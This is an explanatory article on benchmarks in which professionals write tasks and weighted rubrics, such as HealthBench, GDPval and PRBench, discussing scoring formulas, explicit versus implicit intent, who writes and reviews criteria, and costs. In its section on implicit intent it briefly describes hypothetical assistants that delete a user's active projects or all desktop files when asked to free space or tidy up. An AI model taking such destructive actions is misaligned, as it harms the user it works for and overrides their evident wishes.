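# Expert-written professional tasks and rubrics as tests of instruction following

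## What is an expert-written task with a rubric, and why test instruction following with one?

An expert-written benchmark is a test for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in which working professionals write the questions. A doctor, lawyer or analyst writes the kind of request that comes up in the job, and usually a list of points that a good answer should contain. The model answers, and a grader, either a person or another language model, marks which points the answer contains. OpenAI built the two best-known examples, HealthBench for conversations about health and GDPval for computer-based work in 44 occupations.

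A small invented task shows the parts. A property lawyer writes this request in the voice of a baker, and attaches a thirty-page lease:

> I'm about to take a small shop for my bakery on a five-year lease, and the landlord's agent wants the lease back signed by Friday. Can you read it and tell me in under 300 words what I'd be agreeing to?

The request and the attached lease together form the task prompt. The lawyer, who has read the lease, then writes four statements and gives each one a number of points:

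- The answer includes a warning that the tenant would have to pay for roof repairs. (+7)
- The answer includes the fact that the tenant cannot leave before the five years are up. (+5)
- The answer includes at least one change the tenant could ask for before signing. (+3)
- The answer includes an assurance that the lease is safe to sign as it stands. (−6)

The whole list is the rubric. Each statement in it is a criterion, and the points are that criterion's weight. An answer either meets a criterion or does not. The fourth criterion describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points.

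The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four properties that a rubric for language models should have: its criteria are in plain language, the relation between them is explicit, each is independent of the rest, and different graders can check each one and reach the same verdict. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, gives rubric writers more practical rules. A criterion can add or subtract at most 10 points, and it has to be a complete sentence because a fragment like "Discuss with oncologist" does not make clear who should do what. *HelpBench* (2026), on privacy and security advice, has a negative criterion that takes 5 points off an answer for claiming that Tor bridges do not hide a person's use of Tor, an anonymity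 network. The claim is wrong because bridges are meant to hide that use.

Most real rubrics are longer than the baker's. Most tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026) have between 15 and 40 criteria. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten each.

### How the marks become a score

The usual formula adds up the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets, negative ones included, and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

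score = (weights of all met criteria) ÷ (all positive weights)

Suppose a model warns the baker about the roof, explains that the baker can't get out of the lease for five years, suggests no changes, and ends by calling the lease standard and fine to sign. The answer meets the first, second and fourth criteria, so its score is (7 + 5 − 6) / (7 + 5 + 3) = 6/15 = 0.40. Without the final reassurance, it would have scored 12/15, or 0.80.

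An answer containing only the reassurance would score −6/15. Most users of the formula clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, so negative scores become 0, but they clip at different stages. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score separately. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation's score go below zero, and on the related HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* (2026) clips only the final average. Two papers can therefore apply "the HealthBench formula" to identical answers and report different results. If two answers score 0.40 and −0.40, the average is 0.20 when each score is clipped first, but 0 when only the average is clipped.

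Some benchmarks give no partial credit. *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) count an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion, so the baker's answer would fail. Scores under this rule also fall quickly as rubrics get longer. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all of them only about 36% of the time. In June 2026 the best model on ComplexConstraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of tasks, but it could still have met the great majority of individual criteria.

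GDPval's headline results come from experts comparing a model's finished work with a human professional's and saying which is better, not from rubric scores. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) notes that the task writers also wrote rubrics.

### Stated words and intent

Instruction following is the ability to do what someone asks. People use the term in a narrow and a wide sense, and a lot of confusion about these benchmarks comes from mixing up the two.

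In the narrow sense, a model follows an instruction when its output obeys the stated words. The baker asked for under 300 words, so 290 passes and 310 fails. In the wide sense, the model has to serve the intent behind the request, including what the person wants but doesn't say. The baker didn't mention the roof clause because the baker doesn't know it exists. A model could write 290 accurate words on the rent, the deposit and the opening hours, obeying everything in the request, but omit the roof clause and leave the baker with a repair bill larger than the year's profit.

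*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) classes an intent as explicit when the user states its content directly, and as implicit when the system has to infer it. By this definition, "make it bigger" is explicit, even though the system must look at the canvas to find out what "it" is. In the rubrics of *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from work and daily life, "instruction following" covers only explicit requests, and "task success" is a separate dimension.

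*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models meet requirements the user leaves unstated. In one example, a user asks for old documents to be deleted to free up space. Anybody who asks for that wants to keep active projects and files with no backup, but a program that maximises free space might delete those first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, has a cruder example, in which a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models through the benchmark's 205 scenarios, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every unstated requirement in 48.3% of them. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the score partly reflects that selection. The models are also several generations old by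 now.

The literal wording of a request is sometimes misleading. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Taken at face value, the request calls for beginner vocabulary, which would be useless to this person.

The main argument for having experts write rubrics is that they know what matters in a task. A program can count words, but it takes someone who has read many leases to know that the roof clause is what matters in this particular one. A rubric records that knowledge so that a grader without it can apply it. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which supplies expert-written data of this kind, so they have an interest in the argument, but it seems right, if incomplete. They label each criterion as explicit or implicit, so readers can at least see how much of a score comes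 from each kind.

### Where the test prompts come from

Before writing rubrics, benchmark developers need a set of requests. They usually generate these artificially, take them from the logs of real users, or pay professionals to write them.

Artificial tests of instruction following came first. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, which was the standard test for some time. They chose 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or a given closing phrase. They added one to three of these to simple base requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and edited the results by hand, which gave 541 prompts. They used only checkable rules because people disagree about whether a text has "a funny tone" but not about whether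 it contains a comma. Grading costs almost nothing, and anyone can reproduce the results.

The drawback is that the test covers only what a program can check. Mehta and colleagues point out that a model can pass by writing nonsense, as long as it avoids the forbidden characters. A fixed list of 25 rules is also easy to train for. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models with as few as 2 billion parameters, which is very small, were scoring above 80% by 2025. They wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to real users' requests to make a new test, IFBench, on which the leading models of the day scored below 50%. A large part of the IFEval scores had therefore come from familiarity with its 25 rules.

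Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models directly on constraints of this type. One model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A model has to choose between writing a decent recipe and following that rule, and the trained models tended to follow the rule.

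IFBench scores have since climbed as IFEval scores did, only more slowly. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led with 83.3% on the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Scores do not track general ability very well, so following odd formatting rules seems to be a separate and fairly narrow skill. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark, reported that the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the top of Artificial Analysis's general index.

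Taking tasks from chat logs solves the problem of artificial requests. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) selected 1,024 tasks from over a million conversations between real people and chatbots. It excluded very short and very long queries, everything not in English, toxic conversations, and any task that three language models all rated as easy. The tasks are therefore not a plain sample of what people ask, but each came from a real person's request. *Prosa* (2026) does something similar with chats in Brazilian Portuguese, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) with 104 queries from a working financial research service, which keep the vagueness of real use.

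Once a logged conversation is over, nobody can find out what the user wanted, so someone else has to supply the standard for judging a response. In WildBench, two language models drafted a checklist for each task and people reviewed it. One user had asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit with ancient Indian historical references. The checklist repeats those demands and adds a question about whether the essay has a clear and logical structure. That is a reasonable thing to want from an essay, but this user hadn't asked for it and may not have cared about it.

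When professionals write the tasks, the same person can write both the request and the standard for judging the response. He and colleagues had one annotator write both the prompt and its criteria so that the rubric would match the intention behind the request. Tasks written by professionals are also closer to paid work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years in their occupation and had them build tasks from things they had produced at work. The weakness is that these experts know they are writing a test, which affects what they write. He and colleagues told theirs to avoid ambiguous requests and kept only the prompts on which a model had failed. Patwardhan and colleagues call their own tasks "precisely-specified", which real clients' requests rarely are. Expert time is also expensive, so the sets tend to be small. The public part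 of ComplexConstraints has 75 prompts, with 1,559 criteria in total.

Most benchmarks that followed IFEval and WildBench use some form of yes/no checklist. *LIFT* (2026) reviews those that test instruction following, which include InFoBench (500 instructions broken into 2,250 yes/no requirements) and ComplexBench (1,150 instructions from human authors). Among those that test professional work, ProfBench covers fields such as finance, consulting and physics, and PRBench covers finance and law. Artificial Analysis now runs HealthBench and its own version of GDPval alongside a set of 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey. On the Harvey tasks, an answer that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, which suggests that some answers with fabrications had been getting credit under the rubrics alone.

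### Whose reading of the request?

The lawyer who wrote the rubric decided what the baker's request meant, and the 0.40 measures how far the answer agrees with that decision. It also measures how well the model served the baker, but only if the lawyer understood the baker well, and readers can't tell from the score whether that is true.

Suppose a second lawyer reads the same request. This lawyer drops the third criterion because the baker asked what the lease says and did not ask for negotiating advice. The lawyer agrees that calling the lease safe to sign is careless, but reduces the penalty from 6 points to 2 because terms like these are common for small shops. The same answer now scores (7 + 5 − 2) / 12, or 0.83, though neither lawyer has made a mistake about the law.

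*GAPS* (2025), which proposes building medical rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale" for ranking one above another. Guidelines would help with the medicine, but less with what a particular patient wanted to know, and the baker has no guidelines to use.

An author's field also limits what a rubric scores. HelpBench has criteria only for privacy, safety and security, so when a question also asked for relationship advice, its rubric gave no points for that part. The person asking might well care more about the relationship advice.

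Benchmark builders know about the problem and handle it in different ways. *RubricBench* (2026) required its experts to derive their criteria from the instruction alone, so that seeing answers could not influence them. Mehta and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Their rubric writers first read several models' answers, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and only then write criteria. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter have two more experts check that each scenario's unstated requirements are ones most people would share, and they drop the scenario unless everyone agrees. This should catch eccentric readings, but it is less effective against a reading that all three experts share and the user doesn't.

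## How do professionals write the tasks and rubrics?

On a real benchmark, several parties share the work that one lawyer did alone in the bakery example. A company picks the subject, professionals write the tasks, other professionals review drafts and send them back for revision, and a language model often does some of the drafting. Any of them can change what counts as a good answer, so it helps to know who did which part.

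### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from economic statistics before recruiting any professionals. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They used total wages to judge which work mattered, and picked the few occupations in each sector with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. To identify computer work, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using the task lists in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency.

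Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a CV showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants, and each occupation had at least five qualified people. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the group covered companies of different sizes. However, the former employers they name are mostly large organisations such as Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the BBC, and a bookkeeper at a three-person firm might ask for different things.

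Each recruit drew on work from their own job to write a request and supply the finished deliverable, such as a memo, spreadsheet or design. The model's attempt is later compared with this deliverable. Many requests come with reference files, and about two thirds of the tasks require the model to open at least one. The recruit also matched the request to the O*NET list of tasks for the occupation, so that OpenAI could check that the set covered a good range.

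OpenAI's models then screened each submission and flagged tasks that didn't fit the occupation, didn't involve a computer, lacked files, or looked like they would take only five minutes. The writer could ignore these flags, but human review was compulsory. Every task had at least three reviews, and the average was five. A generalist checked the task against the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. Another expert then exchanged feedback and revisions with the writer until the task was good enough.

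Most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks, picked the people whose work was consistently good and trained them as reviewers. The best of those became lead reviewers, who found and trained more. This is a sensible way to keep standards up, but the reviewers' idea of a good task comes from the researchers, so five of their reviews are weaker evidence of a task's quality than five independent opinions would be.

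GDPval's headline win rate comes from pairwise comparisons. An expert in the occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The expert decides what matters in a deliverable only when comparing them, and may care about different things from the expert who wrote the task.

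The task writers' rubrics play no part in this score. They are useful for automatic scoring when paying an expert for every comparison would cost too much. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric score on 79 GDPval tasks to track a small model during training, and the score rose from 65.75 to 73.65. Unlike a win rate, a rubric score doesn't measure whether experts would prefer the model's work to a person's. Papers report both under the name GDPval, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

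### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

For HealthBench, by contrast, physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model wrote most of the conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a large suite of medical tests, a model pipeline generated these conversations from lists that physicians had drawn up, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency before any physician wrote a rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), on a Chinese benchmark of the same type, adds that some conversations came from search queries and some from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and together covered 49 languages and 26 specialties.

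The typical HealthBench user was invented, so the physician had to decide from the message what an imaginary person needed to hear. A GDPval writer, by contrast, knew what the original client or boss had wanted.

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Each criterion has a statement, a weight and a label for one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of the conversations, all with patients or other laypeople, for use in Japan. In this version, 442 of 1,021 labelled criteria are about completeness, 301 are about accuracy and only 41 are about instruction following. In this sample, at least, most of the points are for what a physician thinks a full and correct answer contains, and very few are for doing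 what the user explicitly asked.

HealthBench has two kinds of criteria. Physicians wrote most of them for a single conversation. The rest are consensus criteria, a fixed set of 34 statements that several physicians validated in advance. These cover important behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care, and each can appear in many rubrics, wherever physicians agreed it was relevant. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) put HealthBench questions to Google's AI search summaries. The rubrics for 3,474 of the summaries contained 35,028 conversation-specific criteria and 6,152 uses of consensus criteria, or about 15% of the total. Roughly 30% of all the criteria described something the answer should avoid.

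OpenAI also published a large set of grades from physicians, which researchers use to study how much doctors agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the set contains 60,896 judgments by 186 of the 262 physicians. All the judgments are on the 34 consensus criteria, and the set excludes the tens of thousands of conversation-specific criteria. Agreement figures from this data therefore cover only criteria that several doctors had already agreed on.

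The conversation-specific part was less coordinated. More than one physician could contribute to a rubric, and Hisada and colleagues found that nobody had reconciled the contributions. One rubric both gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 points for stopping it.

For HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, doctors wrote the conversations as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists three areas: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third of the examples came from red-teaming by doctors, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This selection makes it easier to separate strong models, but the scores are less representative of how a model performs in everyday clinical use.

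The rubrics are much shorter than HealthBench's. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) counts 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations, or about two each, compared with roughly ten in HealthBench. The difference in content is smaller, because many criteria contain a list. Some open with "at least one of the following", so any single item earns all the points. Others open with "all of the following", so an answer that misses one item gets no points for that criterion. The official score is also adjusted for length, as *InclusionMed* notes, because the length of an answer can sway an automated grader.

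OpenAI had physicians answer the same requests, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder reports that they scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians earned less than half of the marks even though other physicians wrote the rubrics. Their answers may have been poor, but it seems more likely that rubric writers list everything a doctor could usefully mention, and so reward more thoroughness than doctors normally show when writing to a colleague. The score alone can't show which explanation is right.

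Published guidelines offer a check on the physicians' judgment. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, used a language model to search for a guideline passage supporting each of the 1,135 criteria, with its work inspected by hand. After excluding 150 criteria that weren't clinical, such as those on formatting, it found support for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. The guidelines didn't cover 67, contradicted 28, and cited a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. For this newer benchmark at least, that answers part of the complaint in *GAPS* that nothing ties HealthBench's rubrics to medical evidence. But the check doesn't validate the weights. A guideline might support both a warning about a drug interaction and a reminder to book a follow-up, but it won't show that the warning deserves 9 points and the reminder 3.

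### Five other ways to divide the work

Later benchmarks combine the same elements in different ways. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that sells training data, contains questions on law and finance. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA sought requests in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting that call for a report of several pages. *Xpertbench*, from ByteDance, spans seven fields, including law, education and healthcare. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), from OpenAI, covers biology and drug discovery. In *OfficeTown* (Wei and colleagues), language models play the staff of invented organisations, and the tasks come from the work they hand to each other.

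| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who writes the request | Who drafts the criteria | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Not part of the headline score | A professional, from past work | The task writer | At least three reviewers |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | Mostly a language model | Physicians | Several physicians, for the 34 consensus criteria |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 1,135 | Physicians | Physicians | Physicians |
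| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | A professional | The same professional | A second expert, then an independent one |
| ProfBench | 80 | About 2,450 | A professional | The same professional | One or more expert reviewers |
| XpertBench | 1,346 | About 17 per task | A professional | A language model, then an expert | At least one other expert |
| LifeSciBench | 750 | 19,020 | A scientist | Task writers | At least two rounds of expert review |
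| OfficeTown | 406 | 4,836 | Language models in a simulation | A language model | A language model and 71 experts |

ProfBench assigns the most stages to a single person, who thinks of the request, writes between 15 and 60 criteria and then grades three models' answers against them. Wang and colleagues barred language models from every stage and asked for a written reason for each criterion, so that people would think before adding one. Having one person do all of this gives a rubric that fits what the writer had in mind, but it also makes each task largely one person's view. Only 38 people wrote the 80 tasks. They had an average of about five years' experience after their last degree, and each could write at most five tasks.

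PRBench's 182 contributors are lawyers with a law degree, or finance specialists with a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would care about. In about 30% of tasks, the expert first built up context by talking to an open-weight model for up to ten turns. Akyürek and colleagues discouraged exam-like questions. They encouraged writers to hint at the country or state whose law applied, partly because that leaves less room for dispute about the rubric.

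XpertBench uses a model earlier in the process. An expert who has passed a subject exam and a trial task submits up to three requests, each with a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from each request and its answer. The same expert or another one then revises the draft into the final criteria. A different expert has to infer from the reference answer what the first one cared about, much as the model did.

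The requests in OfficeTown come from models, not working professionals. Wei and colleagues simulate 23 organisations in which models delegate work, review it and ask for changes. They then edit some of the assignments into self-contained tasks. One model drafts the rubric, and a separate model review checks it for errors and gaps. After that, 71 human experts comment on whether the task is realistic and clear, propose edits, mergers and splits, and rate each criterion's importance from P0 (critical) to P3 (optional).

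Hisada and colleagues kept full records of how much experts changed criteria that a model had drafted. GPT-5.5 proposed Japanese versions of HealthBench criteria, and a specialist physician could accept each proposal, go back to a plain translation, rewrite it or delete it. The specialists accepted the model's version for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed the results without knowing where each criterion had come from. At least one of them objected to 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites, so the specialists don't seem to have accepted bad drafts uncritically.

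The kinds of change differed, though. The model tended to add conditions and detail, while the physicians split criteria, removed redundant ones and adjusted weights, which the model had been told to leave alone. Revising these criteria was also easier than the work in XpertBench or OfficeTown, because physicians had already decided what the original criteria should cover. When a model writes the first list, an expert who edits it will notice a wrong item more easily than a missing one.

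### What the reviewers agree on

PRBench has the most quoted figure for quality. A second expert edited each task, and an automated check looked for broken rules. Independent experts then marked each criterion in the finished rubrics "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

That is good evidence that few of the criteria are plainly wrong. It's weaker evidence that another expert would have written the same rubric, because agreeing with a sensible statement is much easier than coming up with it. A reviewer could approve every line in the baker's rubric and still think the lawyer had missed the most important clause in the lease. The figure also doesn't depend much on who drafted the criteria. In Hisada and colleagues' study, both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria, most of which a model had drafted.

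ProfBench's reviewers, by contrast, marked 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. This doesn't show that ProfBench's writers were worse, because its reviewers were looking for ways to improve a draft, while PRBench's validators were looking at work that others had already corrected.

LifeSciBench has the most extensive review. Its 173 writers have doctorates and at least two years in the biotech or pharmaceutical industry. An accepted task went through an average of six rounds of automated checks, which the writers ran, and at least two rounds of expert review. The reviewers checked the facts and spelling, whether the task needed real scientific judgment, and whether the rubric matched the question. Afterwards, 453 other scientists rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they were realistic. Liu and colleagues report that 86.8% strongly agreed, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing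 LifeSciBench* (2026) gives 90.4% for the same question, a difference that neither source explains.

LifeSciBench required each task to have either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of the experts in the field. XpertBench's selection panel, which also looked for tasks that were hard for current models, similarly dropped requests where success depended on subjective preference. Rules like these make grading fairer, since a model shouldn't lose points for taking one side of a question that divides a profession. But they also exclude cases where competent people disagree, such as whether a lease with a bad repair clause is still worth signing, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles those cases.

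### How to word a criterion

PRBench's rules require that criteria don't overlap and that different readers reach the same verdict, two properties that are also on Chen and colleagues' list. Each criterion must also be correct, test exactly one thing and contain all the information a grader needs. Together, the criteria must cover everything a perfect answer would have.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) goes further on a smaller scale. Every medical claim in a criterion needs a traceable source, and the wording has to match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are not interchangeable. Of the fourteen Chinese clinicians involved, two first set the scope and principles, seven then wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. They had to declare conflicts of interest, including any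 involving the models under test. Of all the benchmarks here, this one does the most to keep one person's unchecked opinion out of the score.

LifeSciBench has a published task that shows what the rules look like in practice. The request comes with data on gene activity at thousands of spots across a slice of cervical tumour. It asks the model to sort the spots into four groups, recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies, and report how common each recommended target is inside and outside the tumour. One criterion, worth 2 points, reads:

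> Identifies that 90–100% of tumor spots have F3 expression.

F3 is a gene whose protein a drug could target. The criterion accepts a range because two careful analysts can draw the edge of the tumour slightly differently and get slightly different percentages. Requiring an exact figure would wrongly fail one of them, and accepting "most tumour spots" would let a guess pass. The criterion also contains the answer, so a grader can mark it by reading the response, without opening the data or knowing any biology. It covers only one fact. Naming F3 as a possible target is a separate criterion worth 3 points, and giving the figure for healthy tissue is another worth 1, so a model that finds the target but miscounts the spots gets part of the credit.

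Some experimental evidence supports putting the answer into the criterion. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models of different ability grade 490 pairs of answers to medical questions. Each pair had one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. The results depended heavily on the grader's ability when the rubric was generic, but the gap between graders narrowed when the criteria named specific facts. Farrow and Li's team then removed the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the chance that the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, fell from 0.79 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance). The share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

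Self-contained wording matters even more in ProfBench, because its automated grader never sees the request. A criterion such as "mentions the main risk" would be useless to that grader. In the example that Wang and colleagues published, about a fund that raises money for vaccines by selling bonds, the criterion specifies the risk, which is that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A sample criterion on style is less precise. It requires an answer to present its findings "clearly to allow for effective use", and two readers could easily disagree about whether an answer does so.

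Negative criteria follow the same logic. One in PRBench is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a part of US tax law on splitting up companies. The writer included it because they knew that Section 355 had no bearing on this client's question, and a grader with no legal training can check whether a response mentions it.

### How to set a weight

The rules cover wording in much more detail than weights. PRBench has the most detailed procedure for setting them. The writer puts a criterion into one of six levels, then picks a number within that level. Criteria from +8 to +10 are essential, and an answer without them fails to address the request. Those from +4 to +7 improve an answer but aren't strictly necessary, and those from +1 to +3 are nice to have. The negative levels mirror these, down to −10 for errors that make the answer harmful or invalid. By this scale, the lawyer who gave the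 roof clause 7 points judged that an answer could omit it and still be acceptable, while a lawyer who thought it essential would have to give it at least 8.

XpertBench also combines a label (essential, important or optional) with a number, but the numbers run from 1 to 10, so its rubrics have no penalties. A model that makes a wrong statement only misses the points for the right one, whereas under PRBench's system it can also lose points for the wrong statement. Each company decided whether to include penalties for all its tasks at once, and that choice affects how much a cautious model gains over a reckless one.

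The labels make the numbers more consistent, but the writer still has to decide what is essential to the client, and the resulting rubric can differ a lot from the request. In the LifeSciBench task, the scientist asks for one or two therapies, with figures for those. The rubric gives points for recommending drugs against two targets, NECTIN4 and HER3. It also gives points for naming three more targets, including F3, and the only figures it rewards are those for F3. A model that recommended drugs against NECTIN4 and HER3 and gave the figures for both would have done what the scientist asked, but it would lose 15 of the 76 points for leaving out the other three targets and get none for its figures.

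A thorough analyst might list all five candidates before narrowing them down, and the writer may have had such an answer in mind. But the reviewers were told to check that the question asked for everything in the rubric. OpenAI's announcement describes a different aim, in which an answer can be incomplete because it leaves out an important point that the question didn't ask for. Both aims are reasonable, but a model can't determine from the request which one the rubric's writer intended.

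## What do these benchmarks cost, and how much work do they cover?

All this writing and reviewing takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI calls GDPval expensive to build and run but doesn't give a total cost. Its published figures are enough for a rough estimate, and they help explain why these benchmarks cover so little work.

### What GDPval costs

The writer of each GDPval task reported how long the work takes in real life, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the figure. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied this time by the occupation's median hourly wage to value the deliverable. The average task takes 8.63 hours and is worth $391. Together, the 1,320 deliverables represent about 11,400 hours of work, more than five years for one full-time person, and are worth about $517,000. Half of the tasks are worth less than $150, but one 605-hour task is worth $32,000, or 6% of the total.

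The $517,000 is an estimate of what the work is worth at ordinary wages, excluding review. OpenAI may have paid less for the deliverables, because the experts started from things they had already made in their jobs. But each task had five reviews on average, or 6,600 in total. If each review took an hour at the same average wage of about $45, reviewing would add about $300,000. OpenAI also had to screen many applicants it then rejected, and people with 14 years of experience usually earn more than the median. The total could plausibly exceed $1 million.

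OpenAI only has to build the test once, but it needs graders again for every model. The headline results come from the gold subset, the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human deliverable:

220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons per model

An expert took 109 minutes on average to make each comparison, and that time is worth $86 at median wages. By this estimate, grading one model this thoroughly takes about 3,600 hours and costs $170,000. Doing all 220 gold tasks by hand would take less time, between 1,500 and 2,100 hours. The range comes from two different averages that Patwardhan and colleagues give for how long a professional needs per task, 404 minutes and 9.49 hours.

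Running the model accounted for very little of the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that a GPT-5 deliverable cost 1/474 as much as a human one, which works out to about 76 cents.

The $170,000 estimate could be too high or too low. The 109 minutes come only from the first time each expert graded a given task, when they still had to read the request and all the reference files. Grading another attempt at the same task should go faster. Experts could also rank several deliverables at once, so one sitting might cover more than one model. Elsewhere, Patwardhan and colleagues say only that a comparison took "over an hour" on average. At one hour per comparison, the estimate falls to about 2,000 hours and $94,000.

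However, using median wages probably makes the estimate too low. Patwardhan and colleagues note that such experienced people probably cost more than the median for their occupation. At twice the median wage, grading one model would cost between $190,000 and $340,000. The original test covered seven models, so grading may well have cost as much as building the benchmark.

### Rubrics make testing cheaper

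With a rubric, experts do most of their work at the start, and an automated grader can then apply the rubric to any number of models. Experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each of ProfBench's 80 tasks, according to Wang and colleagues, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total. At GDPval's average wage, those hours would be worth roughly $36,000 to $73,000, not counting the reviewers' time. The real figure was probably higher, because the hourly pay often exceeded what these professionals earn in a full-time job.

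After that, testing a model costs very little. Wang and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI model, with 16 attempts at each of the 40 public tasks, for $48. They then cut the cost to $12 by using the fact that scores vary much less between attempts on some tasks than on others. They put the cost of testing o3 at up to $300 on HealthBench and at $8,000 on PaperBench, which asks models to reproduce machine-learning research.

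Even HealthBench is therefore hundreds of times cheaper to run than GDPval with human graders. That saving is real only to the extent that automated grades match the ones experts would give. OpenAI also offers an automated grader for GDPval, but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes expert-built tests like GDPval as too expensive "for anyone without OpenAI-sized piles of cash". That seems right for a test with 44 occupations and human graders, but not for rubric benchmarks in general. The Chinese benchmark of clinical reasoning involved only fourteen clinicians. A small group can afford to build a good test of one subject, but not of many.

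Running the models has also become expensive. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test whose tasks can run for up to eight hours. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that a task cost $51.41 on average with Claude Opus 5.5, $53.99 with GPT-6 Astra and $16.29 with Gemini 4 Carbon. At Opus 5.5's price, one attempt at each of 1,320 tasks would cost about $68,000, excluding grading.

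### How much work is in GDPval?

GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the US wage statistics, and people in those 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year. Up to 40% of the work in a qualifying occupation could be physical, and GDPval leaves that part out. OpenAI describes the 40% threshold as a starting point for the first version.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval covers the majority of the "work activities" in the O*NET database. The gold subset covers 26 of the 41 activities, which are very broad categories, but only 208 of O*NET's 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. The 1,470 appear to be the tasks listed for the 44 occupations, since that would be about 33 per occupation. The gold subset has five tasks per occupation, which is too few to cover most of them.

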